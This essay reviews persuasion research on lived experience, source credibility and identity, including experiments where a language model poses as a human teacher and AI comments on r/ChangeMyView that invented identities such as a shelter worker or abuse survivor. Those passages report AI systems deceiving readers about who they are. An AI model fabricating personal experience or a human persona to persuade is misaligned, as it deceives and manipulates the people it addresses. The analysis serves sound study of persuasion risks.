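*Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies of what makes people respect a political opponent. This research seems to make the best case for lived experience, but the researchers write that they "leave aside the question of persuasion", because it is possible to respect people without agreeing with them.

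People respect opponents who rely on personal experience more than those who rely on facts. In one experiment, 177 people read about individuals who disagreed with them over taxes, coal or guns because of either a personal experience or facts they had learned. The average respect rating was 4.90 for opponents who relied on experience and 4.46 for those who relied on facts, a gap of 0.38 standard deviations. Yet when 251 people were asked what would make them respect an opposing moral opinion, 56% mentioned facts and 21% mentioned personal experience.

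The result also held outside written descriptions. Research assistants posing as passers-by talked about gun policy with 153 people in North Carolina, and coders who didn't know the purpose of each conversation judged that people showed more respect to an opponent who cited experience. In a group of 425 readers of *New York Times* opinion pieces, people also had more respect for writers who told personal stories. The evidence from television was weaker. In 137 interviews on CNN and Fox News, hosts treated guests who relied on experience as more rational, but the overall link with respect was not statistically significant.

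An opponent who had been through something relevant to guns got an average respect rating of 5.19, compared with 4.40 for one who cited facts and 4.29 for one whose business had gone bankrupt. The bankruptcy did not raise respect above the rating for facts, which suggests that people were treating the relevant experience as a reason and not merely feeling sorry for the speaker. Experiences of harm also got more respect than harmless ones, such as taking a firearms safety course.

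In one of the experiments, 1,897 people read about a Black woman who disagreed with them on guns. Her average rating for respect was 4.70 when she gave no reason, 5.05 when she gave facts and 5.40 when she described an experience. Giving facts therefore raised her rating, but describing an experience raised it twice as much. In another experiment, on immigration, an ordinary person with a relevant experience was rated 4.64, a scientist describing their own research 4.46 and an ordinary person citing facts 4.04. People also rated the ordinary person's experience as truer than the scientist's findings.

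Kubin and colleagues think doubt explains the pattern. An opponent can answer one statistic with another, but it is hard to tell people they did not suffer what they say they did. Consistent with this, people in a further experiment doubted facts most when an opponent used them in a moral dispute. When the dispute was about a non-moral topic such as blenders, or when the speaker agreed with them, they respected facts as much as experience.

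If this explanation is right, fabrication is more worrying, because readers can rarely check the claims they are least inclined to question, and a model can easily generate such claims. But someone who respects the supposed shelter worker may still oppose a 90-day limit.

The size of the effect on respect is also uncertain. The paper gives a pooled estimate of 1.86 standard deviations, but in the individual experiments for which it reports averages, the advantage of experience over facts is only about 0.3 to 1 standard deviation. A second pooled estimate in the paper, 0.58, fits those results much better.

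In *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences*, Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski found across four studies in two countries that adding a personal experience to facts about guns or climate policy could increase tolerance. Many of the AI comments on Reddit also combined the two. But tolerance, like respect, is an attitude toward the opponent, not the policy.

### Telling one's own story and telling someone else's

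To separate the effect of a story from the effect of the speaker having lived it, an experiment would have to keep the events the same and change only who experienced them. One study by Kubin and colleagues comes close. Its 408 participants read about opponents whose views on guns came from harm they had suffered themselves, harm to a friend or relative, or harm to someone they had read about.

| Source of the opponent's view | Average respect |
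|---|---|
| Own suffering | 5.08 |
| A friend's or relative's suffering | 4.66 |
| Suffering the opponent had read about | 4.21 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 0.87 points, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. Participants had noticeably more respect for an opponent who had suffered personally than for one with a second-hand case, and an opponent with an injured friend got about half of that advantage. This is good evidence that people respect lived experience. It is only indirect evidence about first-person narration, since participants read a short description of why somebody held a view, not a story in that person's voice. The result also doesn't show that the first-person version would have changed more minds.

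Speakers can also benefit from telling someone else's story. Gooch (2017), in *Ripping Yarn*, tested a statement in which Joe Biden, then the US vice president, described meeting Barbara Johnson, a retired hospital assistant who could not afford her medication. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for raising high earners' Social Security contributions was 0.72 among people who read the story and 0.68 among people who read nothing. Those who read the story also rated Biden more favourably, at 0.52 against 0.45. Biden did not claim to have experienced poverty in old age, so such a claim cannot explain his higher rating. Gooch suggests that a story about a named person may make the teller seem compassionate.

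In a second experiment, Gooch replaced Barbara Johnson with "seniors" and kept the rest of the story nearly identical. Support for the policy was only 0.02 higher than in the control group, which could easily be chance, and Biden's favourability was no higher than when people saw only his name attached to the proposal. This suggests that the individual mattered more than the plot, though Gooch tested the named and unnamed versions in separate experiments and didn't randomly assign people between them. Among Democrats, however, the unnamed version raised support more than the named one (0.08 compared with 0.04).

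These results weaken the case that the effect of an AI's story comes entirely from invented first-person experience. A model might get much of the benefit by telling readers about a named shelter resident without pretending to be her, though it would still have to invent the resident or find a real one.

### Stories written by AI

Two recent experiments tested stories written by language models, and both measured opinions as well as feelings. In the first, invented narrators described mostly real experiences. For *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with a US school district that was redrawing its school attendance boundaries. They used a model to combine comments from several parents, pupils or staff into a first-person story. One parent who saw the result objected that "we've just created an avatar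 parent".

For the experiment, 198 parents from elsewhere in the United States read four stories about changing school boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned them to stories made up mainly of experiences, mainly of opinions, or of a mixture of the two, or to lightly edited comments from real parents. On a five-point scale, respect for the people behind the stories averaged 3.72 in the experience group and 3.29 in the opinion group. Trust averaged 3.64 and 3.26. The four groups did not differ significantly in how much their views on changing the boundaries in their own districts shifted.

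This experiment confirms that experience can increase respect without any shift in opinion, but it isn't clear evidence that experience has no persuasive effect. Every participant read two stories in favour of new boundaries and two against, so if experience made all four more persuasive, the effects could have cancelled out. The experiment was also too small to detect a slight change. It is therefore a poor guide to how much a one-sided persuader could change opinions with the same material.

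Overney and colleagues also asked participants whether they thought AI had written what they read. In the experience group, 39% suspected it, compared with 33% of the opinion group and 28% of those who had read real comments. When the researchers revealed that a model had written the stories, many people were unconcerned, but several were upset or felt scammed, especially in the groups that had read about experiences. Residents of the district, who knew that the stories were based on real comments and that people had reviewed them, were more accepting.

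In the other experiment, the personal stories were plainly not real testimony, because they were set in the future. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave US parents two descriptions of 2050, one in which the public had backed a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. A control group read both as factual reports, a second group read them as letters from an unnamed person living in 2050, and a third read them as letters from their own child, with details such as name and location filled in.

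The letters raised empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.63 points when they came from a stranger and by 0.54 points when they came from the reader's own child. Support for the policies, on a seven-point scale, differed from the control group's by −0.01 and −0.05 points, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude any gain larger than about 0.2 points. The share of parents who gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity was 3 to 4 percentage points higher after the letters. This difference could be due to chance, but a real effect of up to 10 points is also possible. Letters from the child had no detectable advantage over letters from a stranger, although a child is about as close to the reader as a speaker could be.

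The reports covered the same subject as the letters, so the comparison shows only that the stories did no better than the facts. Both may have raised support. Powdthavee and colleagues also found that the letters made the good future seem less likely, which may have offset the gain in empathy.

The comparison is also flawed. As planned, the researchers analysed only the 1,654 parents who had opened both scenarios, out of 2,422 who passed the other checks. That left 659 people in the control group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the groups began at about the same size, letter readers dropped out more often, and those who remained may have been unusually interested. That would normally make the letters look more effective than they were, so the dropout can't easily explain why they seemed to have no effect.

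### Stories and deltas on r/ChangeMyView

Older threads on r/ChangeMyView show whether stories were associated with successful persuasion before language models could write the replies. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, studied 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015. Seven students judged whether each of 620 posts and comments contained a story, and the researchers trained a model on their judgements to score the rest.

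Comments that contained a story had 1.86 times the odds of winning a delta, after adjustment for length and for differences between commenters and between posters. About 1.1% of comments in the collection won a delta, so this is like going from a 1.1% chance to 2.1%. Of the storytelling features the researchers scored, curiosity, meaning that the text leaves the reader wanting to know more about past events, had the strongest link with deltas. Clearly defined characters who drive the action had almost no link, which is a little surprising if stories persuade mainly through identification with characters.

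These correlations don't isolate the effect of lived experience. The model detected stories of any kind, so a story about a cousin or a historical figure counted as much as one about the writer's own past. Nabhani and colleagues also did not adjust for topic or argument quality. Dating and family life are natural topics for stories, and posters in those threads may also be more willing to change their minds than posters arguing about tax. People who tell stories may also reason more carefully.

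Another problem is that the comparison group must include a lot of back-and-forth conversation, since the threads averaged about 50 comments from 24 participants. A quick clarification contains no story and is unlikely to earn a delta, so including such comments makes stories look more persuasive than they would in a comparison limited to serious attempts to change someone's view. Two earlier analyses of the forum, which used a different story detector, found weaker or negligible links between stories and persuasion.

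Even taken at face value, the association between storytelling and persuasion is too small to explain the Zurich result. If an average human reply in that study had a 2.7% chance of a delta, multiplying its odds by 1.86 would raise the chance to 4.9%. The AI comments averaged about 14.6% across the three conditions. Ordinary human storytelling would therefore account for less than a fifth of the gap, even if every AI comment contained a story and no human reply did. The effect could be larger for a model, because it can invent whatever past best suits the thread.

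## How a speaker's credibility and identity affect persuasion

Psychologists test how much the speaker matters by giving people the same message and changing only its supposed source. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, did this with students in a history course at Yale. Each student read four articles, about selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, the causes of a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article ended with the name of a source that most students trusted or one that most did not. For example, the submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy.

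The trusted sources changed more opinions. Students shifted toward an article's position in 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was not, after subtracting the cases in which they shifted away from it. The gap was 36 percentage points on the topic of submarines, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so the figures for single topics are rough.

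Students answered 84.0% of factual questions correctly after reading trusted sources and 81.5% after reading distrusted ones, so they learned about as much from both. But they were more likely to accept a conclusion when they trusted its source. Among students who had not already agreed with an article, 50.0% thought the facts justified its conclusion when they trusted the source, compared with 36.7% when they did not, even though both groups read the same facts.

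Hovland and Weiss didn't test the article without a named source, so they couldn't tell whether Oppenheimer had made it more persuasive or *Pravda* had made it less so. This matters here because a model that stops claiming to work in a shelter becomes an anonymous commenter, not *Pravda*. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled later experiments and found that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no stated source. They presume that people assume a source is credible unless they learn otherwise. Much of the classic credibility effect may therefore come from bad sources making messages less persuasive. If so, an invented job would add less to a good argument than the gap between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* suggests. But readers probably trust strangers on Reddit less than articles a professor hands out in class, so a claimed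 job could add more on Reddit.

### The sleeper effect

Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again four weeks later. The net shift had fallen by 10.7 percentage points to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen by 7.4 points to 14.0% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Their usual explanation is that people who distrust a source take in its arguments but don't accept them at first. Later they remember the arguments without thinking of the source, even if they could still name it when asked.

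An experiment by Kelman and Hovland in 1953 supports this explanation. At first, a credible speaker was 0.35 standard deviations more persuasive than one who was not credible. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.75 among people whom the researchers reminded of the speaker and 0.02 among those they did not.

The sleeper effect has a poor record of replication. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called it "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" and ran a long series of experiments to find out when it occurs. It appeared mostly when people learned about the source after reading the message. Across the 72 datasets that Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, agreement with discredited messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations over time, the same amount as among people who had received no message. Agreement with messages from credible sources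 fell by 0.21. On average, the gap closed because credible sources lost their advantage, with little sign that discredited messages became more persuasive.

Persuasion did rise over time, by about 0.25 standard deviations, when people had the ability or motivation to think about the message and only afterwards received a reason to discount it. Someone on r/ChangeMyView who reads a shelter worker's argument and later learns that a language model wrote it is in a similar position. If the argument was good, the discovery may reduce its influence only for a while, so exposing a fabricated identity might not undo the persuasion. But people in these experiments usually learned about the source within minutes, whereas the Reddit posters found out weeks or months later, after they had had time to absorb the argument.

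Sometimes people remember the speaker longer than the argument. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, showed students advertisements for an invented student party. Some saw credible candidates with weak proposals, such as a webcam for checking the registrar's queue from home. Others saw strong proposals from candidates who lacked credibility. The researchers then directed students' attention to either the candidates or the proposals. The weak proposals became more persuasive over time when students had focused on the credible candidates, while the strong proposals became more persuasive when students had focused on the proposals themselves. The delay was about 45 minutes in the first two experiments, but the same pattern appeared after two weeks in a third.

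An invented biography is a good way to direct attention to the speaker. A reader might forget why 30 days is too short for a shelter stay but remember that someone who worked in a shelter thought so. Source effects faded in older experiments, but most of those experiments described the source in a line or two and presented the arguments at length, so they are weak evidence that the effect of an invented biography would fade too.

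### Argument strength against expertise

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, separately varied the arguments, their source and how much the listener had at stake. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording, read by the same man in every version, that argued for a compulsory exam in the final year. Half the students learned that the university might introduce the exam the following year, early enough to affect them, and the rest that it would come in ten years. Half heard that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education under a Princeton professor, and the rest that it was based on a report by a class at a local high school.

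The researchers also used two sets of eight arguments. The strong set relied on statistics and other data, including the claim that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak set relied more on quotations, personal opinion and examples, such as the author's friend who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers had chosen the arguments by testing them on other students. Those in the strong set had prompted mostly favourable thoughts, and those in the weak set mostly objections.

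The students' attitudes to the exam, in standardised units where higher is more favourable, were:

| When the exam would start | Supposed source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year | High school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years | High school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

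A separate group who heard no recording averaged −0.18. When the exam could affect the students, strong arguments scored an average of 1.1 units higher than weak ones, while the Commission scored only 0.1 higher than the school class. When it couldn't, the advantage of strong arguments fell to 0.3 and the Commission's rose to 0.7. The interaction between stakes and source was barely statistically significant, with about 18 students per condition. But Chaiken (1980) had already found a similar pattern with likeable and unlikeable speakers, and Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found it again with advertisements featuring either sports stars or ordinary citizens.

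Only two versions of the recording reliably made students more favourable to the exam than students who heard no recording. Both used strong arguments and described an exam the following year. One was attributed to an expert commission and the other to a school class, and they worked about equally well. Among students with nothing at stake, even the commission's recordings did not reliably increase support compared with hearing no recording. The commission seemed more persuasive than the class in this group partly because the class's weak arguments reduced support.

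Students rated how qualified the author was, giving the Commission 6.8 out of 11 and the school class 5.7. They rated the author 7.6 when the arguments were strong and 4.9 when they were weak, a gap more than twice as large. Good arguments therefore raised the author's perceived qualifications more than an expert title did. A model with good evidence may likewise seem knowledgeable without claiming personal experience, and a test that removes its invented biography would not remove that credibility.

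The experiment is a less clear test of argument quality because the strong arguments had more data and the weak ones had more anecdotes, so form varied along with logical support. The weak arguments, which included opinions and a story about someone's career, resembled what an AI persuader with an invented life might write. It's possible that students with something at stake preferred statistics to anecdotes but would still have responded well to a relevant first-hand account. The result is also slightly circular, since "strong" here means that similar students had found the arguments convincing, not necessarily that the arguments were logically sound.

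### When readers rely on the source

Petty and colleagues explained their results by two routes to persuasion. People think about the arguments on the central route, while on the peripheral route they react to cues such as the speaker's expertise, which takes much less effort. Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, reviewed in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012), includes a similar distinction. In this model, people want to reach a certain level of confidence with as little effort as possible. They start with simple rules, such as "experts know best", and examine the arguments only if the rules leave them too unsure and they have the time and knowledge to do so. They can also use the rules and examine the arguments at the same time.

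Another of these rules is "my own group can be trusted", so a shared identity could persuade someone who has barely read the argument. People apply these rules with bias. A reader may trust an expert who supports a cherished belief and dismiss one who challenges it. Claiming to work in a shelter could therefore help persuade readers who are already sympathetic but fail with those who suspect that shelter workers have an agenda.

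A third rule is "argument length equals argument strength". Chaiken's 1980 experiment compared messages containing two arguments with messages containing six, and Petty and colleagues objected that people could have noticed the number of arguments without weighing any of them. The same objection applies to AI messages that are dense with information. A comment that cites six studies may persuade readers because the studies are relevant, or because six studies look impressive. So even if invented experience added nothing to a message's persuasiveness, that would not prove that readers had weighed the reasons it gave.

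In a later experiment, the source changed how people read the arguments. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, gave students a description of a new telephone answering machine, supposedly from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or a promotional leaflet from the discount chain Kmart. The description was clearly favourable, clearly unfavourable or ambiguous, and the researchers told some students that their judgement was important. Students who thought their judgement was unimportant relied on the source alone, even when the description was clear. Those who thought it was important relied mainly on the description when it clearly contradicted what the source had led them to expect. But when the description was ambiguous, a credible source made their thoughts about the machine more favourable, which improved their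 opinion of it.

Similarly, a reader who trusts the writer may never wonder whether the shelter residents who stayed longer had more help from relatives. If asked later, this reader would truthfully say that the statistic on shelter stays was persuasive, although the same statistic from a stranger might not have been. Credibility and argument can therefore have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and readers' own accounts are a poor guide to what persuaded them.

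Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the idea of two routes to persuasion. They hold that people process a speaker's expertise and the content of a message in the same way, as two kinds of evidence. In most experiments, they argue, the information about the speaker was short and simple while the arguments were long, so readers who made little effort relied on the speaker information. When they made the description of the speaker long and detailed, expertise influenced people with a lot at stake. This casts serious doubt on the expectation that careful readers will ignore an AI's invented biography, because a model can spread biographical details throughout a comment, and people who read closely will find more of them than people who skim.

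Both accounts still suggest that a speaker's standing should matter most when the arguments are difficult to judge. The two-route account suggests it should also matter more when readers have little at stake. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, tested these ideas on 53 sets of data covering about 4,500 people. On average, credible sources had an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations over sources that lacked credibility. This fell to 0.21 when researchers measured attitudes again, typically about two weeks later. The size of the advantage depended heavily on what the audience already thought and knew.

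| Audience | Advantage at once | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| No existing opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Existing opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Personal relevance made almost no difference. Among people likely to hold an opinion already, the immediate advantage of a credible source was 0.33 standard deviations on highly relevant topics and 0.31 on others. This conflicts with the result from Missouri. Petty and colleagues assigned relevance at random, which gives better evidence of cause, but they used one topic at one university. Kumkale and colleagues covered many topics, but they had to judge from published descriptions how relevant each one was and how much the audience knew. It is safer to conclude that credibility matters most to people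 who have no opinion yet and little knowledge to form one. It is less certain that credibility also matters more to people with little at stake.

On that evidence, r/ChangeMyView is a poor place to persuade people with a made-up background, because every poster already has an opinion and has usually given reasons for it. The effect might be two or three times as large for a voter asked about an unfamiliar ballot measure. But these experiments mostly compared experts or reputable publications with dubious sources. Trusting someone who claims to have survived abuse is different from trusting an expert, so the 0.24 to 0.75 range may not apply.

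The persuasive effect of messages with no stated source faded by only 0.07 standard deviations, while the advantage of a credible source fell by 0.39 among people with no opinion and limited knowledge. A change of mind that lasts for weeks is therefore modest evidence that the argument caused it, although the student-party experiments show that a memorable speaker can also have a lasting effect.

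### The same words from different people

A speaker's identity can change how people understand a message as well as whether they trust it. In *On Hearing and Interpreting Political Messages*, Kuklinski and Hurley (1994) asked Black and white residents of the Chicago area whether they agreed that Black Americans should rely more on themselves to get ahead. Kuklinski and Hurley attributed the statement to one of four public figures or to nobody. The four were Jesse Jackson (Black, liberal), Clarence Thomas (Black, conservative), Ted Kennedy (white, liberal) and George Bush (white, conservative).

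Black respondents agreed more when the statement came from Jackson or Thomas than when it came from Kennedy or Bush. The speaker's race mattered more than his politics, although his politics would seem a better guide to what he wanted the government to do. Respondents may have trusted a Black speaker more, or they may have heard encouragement in words that sounded like blame from a white politician. In the second case, the speaker's race changed what they took the statement to mean. An AI account posing as a member of the group under discussion could likewise make a harsh remark sound like candid advice.

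Respondents knew far more about these famous men than their race. Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024) avoided that problem in *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*. They showed videos about flu vaccination to Black and white American men without college degrees, varying whether the speaker appeared as a medical expert or a layperson and whether he shared the viewer's race. Laypeople of the viewer's own race promoted vaccination most effectively, especially among the men least willing to be vaccinated.

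This contradicts the rule that experts know best. Alsan and Eichmeyer describe a trade-off in which a doctor is better qualified but socially more distant from a man with little education. The finding also suggests that the invented identities in the AI comments on Reddit shouldn't be dismissed just because they included few formal credentials. Claiming to be an ordinary person in the reader's situation might be more persuasive than claiming to be a doctor. But the speakers in these videos gave no life history, so the experiment is evidence about identity match and apparent expertise, and only indirectly about lived experience.

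### Canvassers and their stories

Political campaigns have a practical interest in whether a messenger must belong to the group being discussed. *When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014), published in *Science*, described canvassers who had supposedly talked to voters door to door in Los Angeles County about same-sex marriage. Gay and straight canvassers both appeared to raise support at first, but only the effect of the gay canvassers, who spoke about their own lives, seemed to last for months. If that had been true, it would have been some of the best evidence that first-hand experience persuades in a way that the same case made by someone else does not.

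The survey data were not genuine. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, who had been planning a similar study, published a list of irregularities in May 2015. Voters' supposed initial attitudes to gay people matched those in an older national survey almost perfectly, and later answers were far more stable than real people's usually are. The survey company that LaCour named knew nothing about the project. Green, who had not collected the data, asked *Science* to retract the article, and it did so that month.

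Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), 56 canvassers visited voters in Miami and talked with them about either transgender people or, for comparison, recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers encouraged voters to think of a time when others had judged them for being different. Among the 501 voters in the study, these conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months.

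Transgender and non-transgender canvassers were both effective, which undermines the claim that only members of the group can produce lasting change. The two kinds of canvasser may still not have been equally effective. A sample of 501, split between two conversations and two kinds of canvasser, could easily miss a moderate difference. The method also relied on the voter's own experience, which was available whoever the canvasser was.

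*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters. In the first, on immigration, some canvassers gave only arguments, while others gave the same arguments, exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations with stories reduced hostility to immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. In the other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

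This is weaker support for experience over argument than it first appears, because the fuller conversation differed in several ways at once. The voter talked as well as listened, and the canvasser was careful not to judge. The effects are also small. Canvassers who were not immigrants could tell a story about an immigrant they knew, so the story had to be about someone in the group but did not have to be the speaker's own.

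Kalla and Broockman's *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023) reports later field and survey experiments on which kinds of story reduce prejudice. The evidence favoured perspective-getting, their term for hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. Prompting people to recall similar experiences of their own, which had been central to the conversations in Miami, seemed less important. This also suggests that a model could use a story to persuade people without claiming it as its own.

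But these experiments measured prejudice, or views on policies closely tied to it. A story about a transgender neighbour is direct evidence of what transgender people are like, so it may be more relevant there than a taxpayer's story is to a debate about tax rates. So even though argument alone failed in conversations about immigration, that is no reason to expect it to fail on every subject.

### Russian accounts that posed as Black activists

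People invented false identities to influence politics long before chatbots could. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation linked to the government, employed people to run social media accounts under false American identities before and after the 2016 US presidential election. In *Black Trolls Matter* (2020), Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues analysed 5.2 million of the agency's tweets. They sorted the accounts by the kind of person each pretended to be, including conservatives, liberals who did not present themselves as Black, and Black activists.

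"Black Trolls Matter," a study of tweets by Russia's Internet Research Agency, found that posing as a Black activist predicted engagement, such as retweets and likes, better than any other factor examined. Earlier researchers had missed this because they grouped those accounts with other left-leaning ones. The agency also used this disguise successfully on Facebook, where its page "Blacktivist" drew 11.2 million engagements, according to a 2019 report by the US Senate Intelligence Committee.

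These figures show that a false identity can attract a large audience, but they are weak evidence about whether it changed anyone's mind. People mostly share posts they already agree with, and a post about police violence may spread widely among people who were already angry about it. The accounts also wrote about different things, and nobody randomly assigned the same tweets to Black activist and white liberal accounts, so the popularity of the Black activist accounts could come as much from their subjects, their style or the news of the week as from the claimed identity.

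Eady and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring persuasion by linking Americans' survey answers to the accounts they followed on Twitter during the 2016 election campaign. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the agency's tweets, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. But exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were an unlikely audience for supposed Black activists. The study is therefore good evidence that the agency's campaign as a whole had little effect on opinion, but much weaker evidence about how its most popular false identity affected the people who believed it was real.

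## Experiments that change who the AI claims to be

Researchers can give a language model a new name and job while changing nothing else about it, which they can't easily do with a human canvasser. Several teams have had a model make the same case both as an AI assistant and as a supposed person. Most found little difference in persuasiveness, though this doesn't prove that a speaker's identity is irrelevant to AI persuasion.

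That conclusion could mean that it doesn't matter whether the speaker is human, whether they have a particular role, or whether they have suffered the thing under discussion. The supposed shelter worker on Reddit claimed to be human and to have a role, while the supposed rape survivor also claimed to have suffered. Existing experiments provide a fair amount of evidence on whether being human matters, less on whether having a role does, and almost none on suffering.

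### The same chatbot as Claude and as Nicole

The closest test of an invented identity comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In a December 2024 online survey, they tried to persuade people that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fees that US state colleges charge state residents. They randomly assigned the 5,198 participants to four groups. One group chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself as Claude, an AI assistant. Another chatted with the same model posing as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, Texas. A third watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy because he had taught undocumented students who did well at school but couldn't afford college. The placebo group watched an unrelated video.

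The two chatbot prompts were nearly identical. Both drew on the training materials from Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments and included instructions to ask questions, name people's emotions, show vulnerability and answer common objections. Nicole's prompt had one extra guideline, ranked above all the others, that the model should not state that it was an AI and should refer to itself only as "Nicole, a 34 year old second grade teacher from El Paso".

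Chen and colleagues measured support on a five-point scale by averaging three questions about immigrants and college costs. Compared with the placebo, the two chatbots together raised support by 0.363 points. The difference between Nicole and Claude was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.033. A standard error is a measure of how far chance tends to push an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side:

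0.00 ± (1.96 × 0.033) = −0.065 to 0.065

0.065 / 0.363 ≈ 18%

Based on these data, Nicole's identity could have contributed at most about 18% of the immediate effect, or reduced it by up to the same amount.

The bound is much looser for lasting persuasion. Five weeks later, the chatbots' effect had fallen to 0.206 points, and Nicole's advantage over Claude was 0.018 points, with a standard error of 0.038. The upper limit on her advantage is 0.018 + (1.96 × 0.038), or 0.092 points, which is 45% of the remaining effect. Nothing in the results suggests that her advantage was that large.

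The chatbots argued for in-state tuition and raised the share of people who supported it by 15.5 percentage points. Support was 2.1 points lower with Nicole than with Claude. The upper limit for Nicole's advantage on this question is about 1 point, or 7% of the effect. This bound is tighter than 18%, but it comes from one question out of three and may be partly due to luck.

The video of the real teacher raised support by 0.349 points, about as much as the chatbots did under either name. Chen and colleagues had picked the video because it had worked well in earlier research, and the speaker's experience was directly relevant. The similar effects favour argument over standing, but only weakly, because a video and a conversation differ in too many ways.

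### What the comparison leaves open

Nicole's invented job as a second-grade teacher gave her little standing on this subject, because teaching children of about seven reveals almost nothing about who can afford college. The man in the video had taught the students the policy would help. Nicole's identity might have counted for more if she had taught those students in their final year of school, or had been one of them.

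The model may also have said little about Nicole's life. Both prompts told it to share stories of undocumented students who had succeeded, and both let it choose between stories and facts. Chen and colleagues don't report how often Nicole mentioned her classroom. If she mentioned her job only in the greeting and otherwise argued as Claude did, the experiment tested a one-line introduction rather than a sustained claim of lived experience.

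Claude may have claimed experiences too in the tuition experiment, which would have narrowed the gap with Nicole. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), a model with a plain assistant prompt invented a past on 22% of turns when users described an experience and asked it to respond in kind. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues prompted an AI assistant to argue against a higher minimum wage. The assistant didn't pretend to be human, but they gave it "personal stories" about a cousin at a grocery store and a friend who owned a diner, and invited it to create similar ones.

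Nicole also typically wrote 19% fewer words than Claude (233 versus 286) but had the same effect. Claude's extra words may have made no difference, or Nicole's identity may have made up for her writing less.

Finally, this experiment tested one issue with an old model. Chen and colleagues found their chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements, while Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found newer models more persuasive than advertisements. A false identity may add less when a model's arguments are stronger, but such a model may also portray that identity more convincingly.

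### Whether people believe the persona

An invented teacher can't gain any standing with people who know she is software. Chen and colleagues report no check of whether participants believed Nicole was real. The greeting printed in their appendix gives reason to doubt it, because it begins with "AI Assistant:" for Nicole as well as for Claude. This may have been a label in the code that participants never saw, but if they did see it, the disguise failed from the start.

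The 18% bound would be weaker if some people didn't believe Nicole was human. If only half of the people who met her believed it, and her identity had no effect on the rest, the average difference between Nicole and Claude would be half the difference among believers. The bound for believers would then be about 36%.

Half is a plausible figure, judging by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They told some participants that they were talking to an "expert", without saying outright that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of these participants clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The model reduced false beliefs by similar amounts among those who thought it was human and those who thought it was an AI. This is some evidence that believing an AI is human adds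 little to its persuasiveness, but the researchers did not randomly assign who would suspect an AI, and those who did may have differed from the others in how easily they change their minds.

Disguising a chatbot as a human takes effort. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, added delays and spelling mistakes to a model's replies and ran the study only during office hours. Even so, 87 people, roughly a third of those told they were talking to a human, doubted it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used no disguise and did not tell one group what they were chatting with, and 98–99% of that group still said afterwards that it was an AI.

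Single messages are much harder to identify as AI-written. In an early experiment in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 94.4% of people who read a message by a language model thought a human had written it. They also rated its author as better informed than readers of human messages rated theirs, which suggests that a good argument can make its author seem credible without any personal details.

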